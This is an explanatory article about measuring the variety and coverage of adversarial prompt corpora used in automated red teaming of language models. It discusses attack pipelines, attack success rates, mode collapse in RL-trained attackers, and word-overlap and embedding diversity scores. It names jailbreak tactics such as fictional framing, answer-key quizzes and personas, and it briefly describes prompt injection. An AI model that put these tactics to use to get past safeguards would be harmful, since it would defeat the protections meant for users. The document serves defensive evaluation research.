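# Measuring the Diversity and Coverage of Synthetic Adversarial Prompt Corpora

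## What an adversarial prompt corpus contains and why its variety is measured

An adversarial prompt corpus is a collection of prompts that people or models write to make a language model misbehave. Developers use these collections to test whether a model misbehaves and to train models to resist such prompts. Attacking one's own system in this way is called red teaming. People used to do most of this work by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models now write many of the prompts, thousands at a time.

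Once prompts became easy to produce, developers' main concern shifted from quantity to variety. A corpus of 100,000 prompts that all try the same trick may prepare a model for little beyond that trick, so developers want to measure how varied a corpus is before they train on it.

### From seed prompts to a training set

The historical starting point is the three-stage pipeline in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model writes test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model, and the classifier was a much smaller model that the team had tuned to detect offensive replies. The team prompted the generator with a single line inviting a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million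 distinct questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The team then used those questions as examples for the generator to imitate, and later to train it.

Newer pipelines have the same structure but use different components. The seeds are now often lists of harmful requests, such as the 520 in the AdvBench benchmark, and the generator rewrites each request until the target complies. Where developers keep only the successful attacks, the judge's blind spots affect the corpus, because any attack it wrongly marks as a failure is left out of the training set.

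The last stage of the pipeline depends on what developers are training. To train a model to refuse attacks, they pair each attack with the answer they want, usually a short refusal, and mix in harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. To train a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or replies, they use the corpus as examples to block and ordinary traffic as examples to let through. An agent, a model that reads files or web pages and acts through tools, faces prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the data it reads to divert it from its user's task. The corpus for an agent consists of documents containing such instructions, and developers train the agent to carry on with the user's task.

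### Four layers in which prompts differ

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in the autumn of 2024 in which 457 people enrolled to try to make three assistants fail: a meal planner that should not give harmful food advice, a travel adviser that should not make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film guide that should not reveal spoilers. Two prompts aimed at these assistants can differ in four ways.

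| Layer | One prompt | Another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category (the class of harm) | Seeks a film spoiler | Seeks an impossible travel plan |
| Intent (what the attacker wants) | How a certain mystery film ends | Who dies in a certain series |
| Tactic (how the prompt tries to get past the model's training) | Asks outright for the ending | Asks for a quiz whose answer key contains the ending |
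| Wording | "How does the film end?" | "Tell me the film's ending." |

A change only in the bottom row is surface variation. The upper layers are fairly easy to separate from the lower ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent an attack as a base prompt, which carries the intent, plus a transformation that turns it into the text the model receives. But turning a question into a quiz and swapping one synonym both count as transformations, so their notation doesn't distinguish tactic from wording.

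Researchers disagree about where to draw that last line. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose prompts posed as work on a documentary, a screenplay, a training course or a consultancy job. They counted these pretexts as surface variation on one tactic, the benign fictional or professional scenario. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) sorts attacks into seven families and separates fiction, invented backstory, personas and claimed authority. Under that scheme, the same four pretexts would probably count as two or three tactics. Any count of tactics therefore depends on how finely researchers divide them.

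### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the items of a corpus differ from one another. Coverage is the share of a stated list of categories, tactics, or category-tactic pairs that the corpus includes. Unlike coverage, diversity can be measured without an outside reference.

Suppose each of the three assistants counts as one harm category, and a corpus contains 300 prompts. If 298 of them ask for the ending of the same film in nearly the same words, one targets the travel adviser and one targets the meal planner, coverage is 3 out of 3. Average diversity is close to zero, however, because almost 99% of all possible pairs are near-copies of each other. If all 300 prompts instead ask for different spoilers, using many different tactics and varied wording, diversity is high but coverage drops to 1 out of 3.

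Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red teaming in terms of coverage, as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". They also report complaints about lists of harm categories, namely that developers' categories crowd out those users might name and that popular lists are too general for a particular setting. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that coarse lists miss rare cases. Even a category that has prompts may contain few clear violations. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "Political Activities" prompts in one published test set, all meant to violate providers' usage policies, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule.

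### What a success rate leaves out

Red-teaming papers routinely report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the target misbehaves. The choice of unit greatly affects the result. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the published figure usually counts goals met, regardless of how many tries each took. One study they examined allowed 392 tries per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98%. In their own test on a Llama 2 chat model, requests with no attack applied reached an ASR of 83% when each was sampled 50 times at a very random sampling setting.

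The judge's errors also distort the measured attack success rate (ASR). If the judge correctly flags a fraction TPR of successful attacks and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of failed ones, the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. In one worked example, two models each misbehave half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its errors are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly wrongly flagged failures on the second, so the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%.

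Even if all of that were fixed, the ASR would still not measure variety, because it averages the results of individual prompts without comparing the prompts to each other. For example, a corpus made of a thousand copies of one prompt that reliably succeeds would score close to 100%.

Developers also compute an ASR on the defended model after training, and its meaning depends on which attacks they use. A held-out attack is an attack type that they exclude from training and use only for testing. For example, they might train the film guide against fiction and quizzes, and then test it with translation requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use "held-out" for target models that their attacker was not trained against. An adaptive attack is one that somebody revises in response to the defended model's behaviour, so no fixed corpus can contain it beforehand.

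Variety matters for both tests, since a model that has learned to resist one trick may fail on the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attack success rate (ASR) against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on real-world jailbreak prompts, which are built to get past refusals. The researchers suggest that their attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain the gap, but they did not run the comparison needed to test this.

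### Why generators narrow

A generator rewarded only for success tends to settle on a few outputs that earn the reward. Researchers call this mode collapse, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it often happens even when many different outputs would earn the same or nearly the same reward.

A generator trained to elicit offensive replies can collapse onto a single question, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022. They trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-reward outputs become more likely, and added a penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this collapse. With the weakest penalty they tried, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see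 it worked well. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those of paid human adversaries (on self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap) and about as effective.

The arithmetic of a newer training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the process easy to follow. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one request, and each prompt gets a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its training weight, called the advantage, is

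A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 prompts succeed, with each success scored 1 and each failure 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so after normalization each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the words of the successful prompts more likely and those of the failed prompts less likely. If three of the four successes used a fictional framing, training reinforces that tactic three times and the other tactic once, with no bonus for the fourth prompt being different. The next batch contains more fictional framings, so more of its successes use them, and the cycle repeats.

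A drift penalty slows this down without changing the direction. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard result that, at the ideal end point of such training, an output's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If R is a prompt's chance of success and β is 0.05, a prompt that works 60% of the time gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over one that works 40% of the time. Real runs stop well short of the end point and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the factor of 55 only illustrates how a modest advantage can grow.

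The same formula leaves equally successful prompts in their original proportions, which should in theory preserve them, but training does not always achieve this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested toy models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, from eight random starting points. On average, 99.6% of the outputs ended up valid, while entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when only one output remains, fell to 0.23.

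The obvious fix is to reward variety, and the results so far are mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a run in which a penalty for resembling reference attacks slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones. The same penalty made training collapse when added to the configuration that had worked best without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead rewarded their attacker for less predictable word choice. Success fell by about ten points, and the attacks changed mostly in phrasing.

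### A recent measurement

Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported, using models and benchmarks that anyone can download. Each of three runs trained an attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) against a defender (Phi-4-mini) for 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests and was rewarded only for success. Between updates, it wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other requests, and Tava measured diversity on those prompts.

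The measure starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. For each request, Tava averaged the distances between all pairs of its valid prompts. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is the sum of these averages for the trained attacker divided by the same sum for the untrained one. A value of 1 means that training did not change the spread. Before training, Tava decided to call the attacker less diverse only if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective.

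| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Requests whose first prompt succeeded, untrained → round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. In two of them, the spread rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. Across checkpoints, ADR tended to be lower when success was higher, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, so ranking these attackers by success alone would have favored the narrower ones. Both measures also change with training time, so neither necessarily causes the other to change.

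The mix of tactics also shifted. Hypothetical framing, such as fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14% of successful attacks over the first three updates to 63% over the last three. By the end, it accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3, where three other families of tactics also had sizeable shares, yet the two runs had almost the same ADR. This suggests that embedding spread is a poor guide to how many tactics are in use, although the comparison is loose because the tactic shares come from training attacks and the ADR from the separate test requests.

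Some of the decline may come from prompt length. Longer prompts are closer together in embedding space even before training, and prompts in two of the runs roughly doubled in length by the end. Comparing only prompts of similar length gives final values of 0.68 to 0.72, with intervals that all extend above 0.75. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results, which makes the intervals look more reliable than they are. No human checked the tactic labels.

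*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether the attacker narrows because the defender learns to refuse one attack after another, leaving fewer that work. When the defender was frozen, the attacker narrowed sooner. After 12 attacker updates, ADR was 0.50 with the frozen defender and 0.89 with one that kept learning. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure, whether or not the defender had changed in between. This fits the explanation that rewarding only success amplifies an existing advantage, but each condition was run only once, and Tava does not attribute the narrowing to a single cause.

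## Word-overlap scores: self-BLEU, distinct n-grams and compression

The simplest way to assess variety is to measure how much wording the prompts in a corpus share, which requires no embedding model or labels. Perez and colleagues used one such score, self-BLEU, to compare their generators in 2022, and red-teaming papers still report it.

Most of these scores use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "How do I bake bread" contains five unigrams (n = 1) and four bigrams (n = 2).

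### From BLEU to self-BLEU

BLEU measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in one or more reference texts. Researchers designed it for machine translation, where the references are good translations and a high score is desirable. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025) lists about a dozen studies that used it to compare generated medical text with real text. When the references are other prompts from the same corpus, a high score means that the prompt repeats wording found elsewhere in the corpus.

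The calculation begins with clipped n-gram precision:

p_n = matched n-grams in the text / all n-grams in the text

Clipping limits the number of times an n-gram can count as matched to the most times it occurs in any single reference. For example, "bread bread bread" scores 1/3 against "how do I bake bread" with clipping and 3/3 without it.

Very short texts would still score too well, since the single word "bread" has a precision of 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the text and r is the length of the reference (the closest in length, if there are several), then

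BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

A text half as long as its reference has its score multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The final score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the precisions, with equal weight on each n-gram length, as *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If we score "How do I bake bread" against the reference "how do I bake cake", ignoring capitals, four of the five words match, so p₁ = 4/5. Three of the four bigrams match, so p₂ = 3/4. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and BLEU-2 is √(0.8 × 0.75), or about 0.77. BLEU-4 is about 0.67. BLEU-5 is 0 because the only five-word sequence is the whole sentence, which doesn't match, and one zero makes the product zero. Some software adds a small constant to avoid this.

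If the reference is instead "what is the way to make a loaf", no words match, so BLEU is 0 at every n-gram length, even though the request is nearly the same.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators, proposed self-BLEU as a way to detect mode collapse. Each text in a corpus V takes a turn as the candidate, with all the others as references, and self-BLEU is the average:

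Self-BLEU(V) = (1/|V|) × Σ BLEU(t, V without t), summed over every text t in V

For a corpus of just the three baking prompts, the individual BLEU-2 scores are 0.77, 0.77 and 0, so self-BLEU is 0.52. Replacing the loaf question with "where can we see a film tonight" would leave self-BLEU at 0.52, because a paraphrase and an entirely new request have the same effect on the score if neither shares any words with the other prompts.

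### Why published values cannot be compared

Three red-teaming studies report diversity figures derived from self-BLEU. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded 12 seed prompts into 4,800. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had a model rewrite attack prompts from the viewpoint of invented people. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker for novelty, partly by using 1 − BLEU as a reward. These studies and *Texygen* calculate their figures differently.

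| Study | Calculation | More varied means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All other texts as references; separate scores for BLEU-2 to BLEU-5 | Lower | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues | All pairs of prompts; average over n = 1 to 5 | Lower | 0.30 to 0.94 |
| Deng and colleagues | 1 − self-BLEU, with unigrams only | Higher | 0.49 to 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Successful attacks only | Higher | 0.04 to 0.84 |

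The easiest mistake with these scores is to misread which direction means more variety. Zhao and colleagues label a column "Self-BLEU", but higher values in it mean more variety, the reverse of ordinary self-BLEU. An attacker trained only for success scores 0.037 in that column, while their own attacker scores 0.746 at a similar success rate. A reader who took these for ordinary self-BLEU scores would think the first attacker was more varied, though its attacks are nearly identical to one another. Li and colleagues label their score "DIV", for diversity, although lower values mean more variety.

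N-gram length also changes self-BLEU values and sometimes the ranking of models. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on image captions, a baseline model's self-BLEU was 0.916 using BLEU-2 and 0.408 using BLEU-5. TextGAN looked slightly more varied than SeqGAN on BLEU-2 (0.942 against 0.950) but far more repetitive on BLEU-5 (0.746 against 0.489). Two models can reuse short phrases about equally often while one reuses longer phrases much more often.

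Papers also differ in the references they use. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and kept the highest BLEU score. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes self-BLEU as a comparison with earlier sentences only, which would make the result depend on the order of the sentences in the corpus. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, average over all pairs.

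The choice between these methods can affect the score more than the prompts do. Suppose 100 prompts form 50 pairs like the bread and cake questions, with no words shared between pairs. The highest-match method gives 0.77, because every prompt has a near-copy. The pairwise average is only 0.008, because each prompt has one match of 0.77 and 98 scores of zero.

### Correcting for corpus size

A larger corpus will usually have a higher self-BLEU when all the other prompts serve as references, because each prompt has more others it could match. Suppose a generator uses ten templates equally often. In a sample of 5 prompts, a given prompt has a 34% chance of sharing its template with at least one other (1 − 0.9⁴). In a sample of 50 from the same generator, the chance is over 99%.

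This problem is common in red teaming because researchers often measure variety only among successful attacks, and some methods succeed far more often than others. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 88.5%, so with equal numbers of attempts, the largest set of successes would be almost 900 times the size of the smallest.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, correct for this by computing self-BLEU on random subsets of a fixed size k:

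Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V that contain k texts

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the average is estimated from 100 random ones. Earlier work often drew a single subset, which gives a noisier estimate of the same average.

The correction makes corpora of different sizes comparable, provided that k and the rest of the calculation are the same. It also hides scattered duplicates. In a corpus of 10,000 prompts where each prompt has one near-copy, a random subset of 100 that includes a given prompt also includes its copy only about 1% of the time. Self-BLEU⁽¹⁰⁰⁾ would therefore be almost the same without the near-copies, so developers need to search for them separately.

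### Distinct-n, n-gram entropy and compression ratio

Other scores treat the corpus as one long text and measure how repetitive it is. *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data* (Chaudhary, 2025) explains several of them using tiny corpora, including one with "Call an Uber" once and "Play the music" 100 times.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. The repetitive corpus has 4 different bigrams out of 202, so distinct-2 is 0.02. If each sentence appeared only once, distinct-2 would be 1. Some papers report the value for each n separately, while others multiply or add the values. Shaib and colleagues add distinct-1 to distinct-4 and call the result the n-gram diversity score, which has a maximum of 4.

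N-gram entropy also takes account of how evenly the n-grams occur:

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is an n-gram's share of all n-grams in the corpus. With one copy of each sentence, the four bigrams each have a share of 1/4 and H is ln 4, or 1.39. In the repetitive corpus, two bigrams make up 99% of the total and H falls to 0.75.

Compression ratio is the size of the original text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Chaudhary's repetitive corpus has a ratio of 16.3, while the collections of ordinary prose below mostly have ratios between 2 and 3. Chaudhary describes the ratio in words as compressed size over original size, as do Shaib and colleagues, but their numbers follow the definition given here.

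Gzip detects repeated text only within a window of about 32 kilobytes. If attack prompts are 3,000 characters each, that window covers roughly the last ten prompts, so gzip can miss two near-copies at opposite ends of a file. Shuffling a corpus can therefore change its compression ratio, particularly if the generator wrote similar prompts one after another.

A variant of the compression ratio replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing. The bread and cake questions then become identical, so this variant is good at finding sentences that share a template but use different words.

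### The effect of length

Longer prompts lower distinct-n, because common words and phrases keep recurring while new ones become rarer. They usually raise n-gram entropy, because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of n-grams. A change in prompt length alone can therefore make a corpus look less varied on one score and more varied on the other. Chaudhary suggests dividing the entropy by its maximum, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

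Shaib and colleagues measured the effect of text length using 500 news articles. The full articles averaged 452 words and had an n-gram diversity score of 2.64 and a compression ratio of 2.62. The first three sentences of each article, about 76 words, had scores of 3.04 and 2.37. These excerpts appear more varied on both measures, although they come from the same articles.

They also scored summaries that six language models wrote of these articles, before and after cutting every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article. The table shows compression ratios for four of the models and for the human summaries.

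| Writer | Average words | Full summaries | Cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |

StableLM looks the most repetitive when the texts are at full length, but Llama-2 does once they are cut. This may be because Llama-2 opened many summaries with similar phrases, which take up a larger share of a shortened text. Cutting discards repetition near the end of long texts, and it requires rescoring all the other corpora whenever a corpus of shorter texts is added.

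When texts are already the same length, their scores can be compared without cutting them. On a second news dataset, Flan-T5's summaries and the human ones were both 21 words long, so length cannot explain why Flan-T5's had a compression ratio of 2.67 and the human ones 2.28.

The evidence on self-BLEU and length is less clear. Shaib and colleagues found only a weak correlation, but their pairwise scores were all between 0 and 0.047, so there was little variation to correlate with length. Li and colleagues got their lowest self-BLEU, 0.30, by shortening prompts that had scored 0.39 as a group. Shortening a prompt adds no new intent or tactic, so the lower score is weak evidence of more varied attacks.

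### Choosing among the scores

Many of these scores are partly redundant. Shaib and colleagues found that compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with the other n-gram scores, except self-BLEU. They recommend reporting compression ratio with its part-of-speech version, self-BLEU and a self-repetition score, and always including text length. Self-repetition counts how often a text's four-word sequences appear in other texts, takes the logarithm of that count plus one, and averages the result over the corpus.

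Computing time also matters for large synthetic corpora. A set of 50,000 prompts contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and Shaib and colleagues estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions. Compression is fast enough for routine use.

They therefore left out the pairwise scores when they compared five sets of instructions used to train language models. Unnatural Instructions, which is almost entirely machine-written, had a compression ratio of 4.19, while the other four ranged from 2.58 to 3.12. After they controlled for length, its ratio rose to 6.04, and the others ranged from 2.37 to 3.30. The order of the other sets was less stable, and Dolly, which people wrote, went from the most varied to third. A very repetitive corpus has a clearly higher ratio either way, but small differences between corpora may depend on how one handles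 length.

### Do personas make synthetic data more varied?

A popular way to get more varied text from a model is to have it write in the voices of many different people. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this with the scores above in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. They first compared two sets of persona-generated prompts with two human-written sets. The synthetic sets did worse on every score, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20 against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets. The paper does not report prompt lengths for this comparison, so length may account for part of the gap.

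Next, they gave language models 100 creative-writing prompts, with or without a persona. Personas were either detailed, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, or coarse, such as "a PR manager". In some conditions they also capped each answer at roughly the length of the human answer to the same prompt. The compression ratios below are for the models' answers. The human answers had a ratio of 2.51.

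| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| No persona, length cap | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Coarse persona, length cap | 2.51 | 2.24 |
| Detailed persona, length cap | 2.51 | 2.20 |

The extra detail in the personas made little or no difference. For Llama, the length cap lowered the compression ratio by 0.20, while a persona lowered it by only 0.06. For DeepSeek, a detailed persona had slightly more effect than the cap. Detailed personas made Llama's answers look more varied on compression ratio but less varied on self-repetition, which rose from 1.89 to 2.50. A study that reported only one of these scores could have concluded that detailed personas increased variety or that they reduced it, depending on the score.

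Deng and colleagues tested the effect of personas on attack prompts, using GPT-4o as both attacker and target. Their baseline generator scored 0.61 on 1 − self-BLEU. Adding a fixed red-teaming expert persona lowered this to 0.49 or 0.51, depending on the persona, while the attack success rate rose from 11% to 18% or 28%. When a model invented personas to suit each prompt, the scores were 0.62 for experts and 0.67 for ordinary users. These results suggest that reusing one persona narrows the vocabulary and that changing it for each prompt avoids this. The study gives no margin of error for these scores, and they count only single words, so they don't capture repeated phrases or sentence templates.

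### What word overlap detects and what it misses

Word-overlap scores are good at finding templates and near-copies. If a generator keeps filling in one sentence pattern, compression ratio and self-repetition will rise. Researchers can then look up the repeated text. Shaib and colleagues' software lists the most common part-of-speech patterns and exact phrases and highlights them in each document. Even a simple word count would have revealed that the 2022 attacker kept generating questions about being invisible.

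Word-overlap scores cannot detect repeated meaning. In Chaudhary's example, "Play the music" and "Start a song" count as completely different because they share no words. The same is true of an attack and its translation, or of two prompts that use the same tactic in different vocabulary. Random strings of words would score as even more varied, which is one reason to check quality separately, as Zhao and colleagues did by limiting gibberish during training.

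Overlap can also be high when the prompts differ in an important way. Suppose a corpus for testing the film guide contains 50 prompts, each with the same 200-word fictional framing followed by a ten-word request for a different spoiler. Even if the requests had no words in common, any two prompts would have a BLEU-4 of about 0.95, because the framing makes up 95% of the text. That score reflects the single tactic but does not reflect the 50 different intents. If the generator reworded the framing for each prompt, self-BLEU would drop sharply, although the corpus would still contain one tactic and the same 50 intents.

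## Embedding-distance scores and what they respond to

Embedding-distance scores measure how far apart the prompts' embeddings are, so they should detect paraphrases that word-overlap scores miss. In practice, they respond most strongly to a prompt's topic, which makes them a weak guide to how many tactics a corpus contains.

### From text to cosine distance

An embedding is a vector that should point in a similar direction for related texts. It has the same number of entries however long the text is: 384 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small free model, and 3,072 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

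cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, or 0.04 in this example. Some papers halve it to make it run from 0 to 1, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula.

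### Summarizing a corpus in one number

The most common summary is the mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance over all pairs of prompts. Nearest-neighbour distance instead averages each prompt's distance to the prompt most like it.

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score estimates how many distinct prompts a corpus effectively contains. The calculation starts with an n × n table K of the similarities between all n prompts, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n and computing the eigenvalues of the result gives n numbers λ that add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the corpus that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

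Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

This is an effective number. It equals 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if every pair has similarity 0.

Suppose a corpus contains two different prompts, each appearing twice. If the two have similarity 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2, which matches the number of distinct prompts. If their similarity is 0.6, the nonzero eigenvalues become (2 + 1.2)/4 = 0.8 and (2 − 1.2)/4 = 0.2. The entropy falls to 0.50 and the score to about 1.65.

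Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, proposed an alternative called DCScore. It imagines a classifier that receives a prompt and has to pick out which item in the corpus it is. A prompt unlike all the others is easy to identify, while one with an identical twin gets a probability of at most one half. DCScore adds up these probabilities of a correct answer:

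DCScore = Σᵢ [exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how sharply the classifier separates similar prompts. Four prompts with pairwise similarity 0 score 4.00 at τ = 0.1 but only 1.90 at τ = 1. The paper's claim that DCScore equals n when all samples are distinct therefore holds for cosine similarity only as τ gets small.

The paper also presents DCScore as needing less computation than the Vendi score. For a general similarity measure and n prompts, DCScore's final step takes on the order of n² operations, while the Vendi score's takes n³. With plain cosine similarity, however, the paper's own formulas give the Vendi score a lower operation count whenever the corpus has more prompts than the vectors have entries. For 50,000 prompts and 384-entry vectors, the Vendi score needs roughly 130 times fewer operations.

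The table compares the four scores on corpora of four prompts each.

| Corpus | Mean distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi | DCScore (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, similarity 0 between pairs | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two identical pairs, similarity 0.6 between pairs | 0.27 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Four different prompts, all with similarity 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.05 | 3.31 |

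The last two corpora have the same mean distance, although one is half duplicates.

### Intent moves the score more than tactic

All of these scores depend on what the embedding model treats as similar. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for attack prompts. The researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and tactics from two published lists, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write prompts that combined each request with each tactic. They embedded the prompts with two models and averaged the cosine similarity of pairs that shared an intent, a tactic or both. The results below are for nine tactics from PAP, a list of persuasion techniques.

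| What the two prompts share | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and tactic | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| Intent only | 0.607 | 0.553 |
| Tactic only | 0.392 | 0.388 |

With the Qwen model, changing the tactic lowers similarity by 0.098, while changing the intent lowers it by 0.313, about three times as much. With OpenAI's model, the drops are 0.129 and 0.294.

A corpus can therefore get a high score by covering many topics with one tactic. If every pair of prompts had exactly the average similarity that the Qwen model gave for its type, nine prompts that pursue one intent with nine tactics would have a mean distance of 0.393 and a Vendi score of 3.9, while nine prompts that use one tactic on nine intents would have 0.608 and 6.1.

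Pooling prompts across intents makes this worse. If a corpus has ten prompts for each of ten intents, 4,500 of its 4,950 pairs involve two different intents, so the average pairwise distance mostly measures how different the intents are.

Embedding distance also responds to wording. On the Qwen model, prompts with the same intent and tactic are still 0.295 apart on average, compared with 0.393 for prompts with the same intent but different tactics. Keeping the tactic the same therefore reduces the average distance by only about a quarter. This may be why two of Tava's training runs ended with nearly the same embedding spread but very different mixes of tactics.

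The gap between intent and tactic could be smaller for other corpora. Persuasion techniques resemble one another, so a list that included translation or role play might produce larger drops. One model wrote all the prompts, and Song and colleagues report no check that each prompt used its assigned tactic. They also give no figure for pairs that share neither intent nor tactic, which would show how much of the 0.392 comes from the shared tactic.

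### Masking the goal or projecting it out

The simplest way to reduce the influence of topic is to mask the attacker's goal before computing the embeddings, by replacing the words that state it with a fixed placeholder. For example, "Write a film-club quiz whose answer key gives the ending" becomes "Write a film-club quiz whose answer key gives GOAL".

The masked prompt still contains "film-club", so some of the topic remains. Masking works worst on prompts that never state their goal in one place, as when an attacker spreads a request over several messages. It can also delete the tactic along with the goal, because some tactics consist of how the goal is phrased, for example as a euphemism. Using the same placeholder in every prompt also makes them all slightly more similar.

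Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that works on the vectors instead of the text. They had noticed that their attacker wrote prompts on different harmful subjects that followed one pattern, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece. Their method has four steps:

1. Embed a plain example attack for each goal in the current training batch.
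2. Find a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q, that together span those goal vectors.
3. Subtract from each attack's vector v the part that lies along those directions: v_style = v − QQᵀv.
4. Compute cosine similarity on what is left.

For example, two attacks might have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first entry represents intent. Their cosine similarity is 0.64. Removing the intent component leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), whose similarity is 0, so the original similarity came entirely from the shared intent.

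The example attacks in step 1 are whole prompts with their own style, such as a line addressed to any AI reading the page, so projecting them out removes that style as well as the goal. The number of directions removed also depends on how many goals are in the batch.

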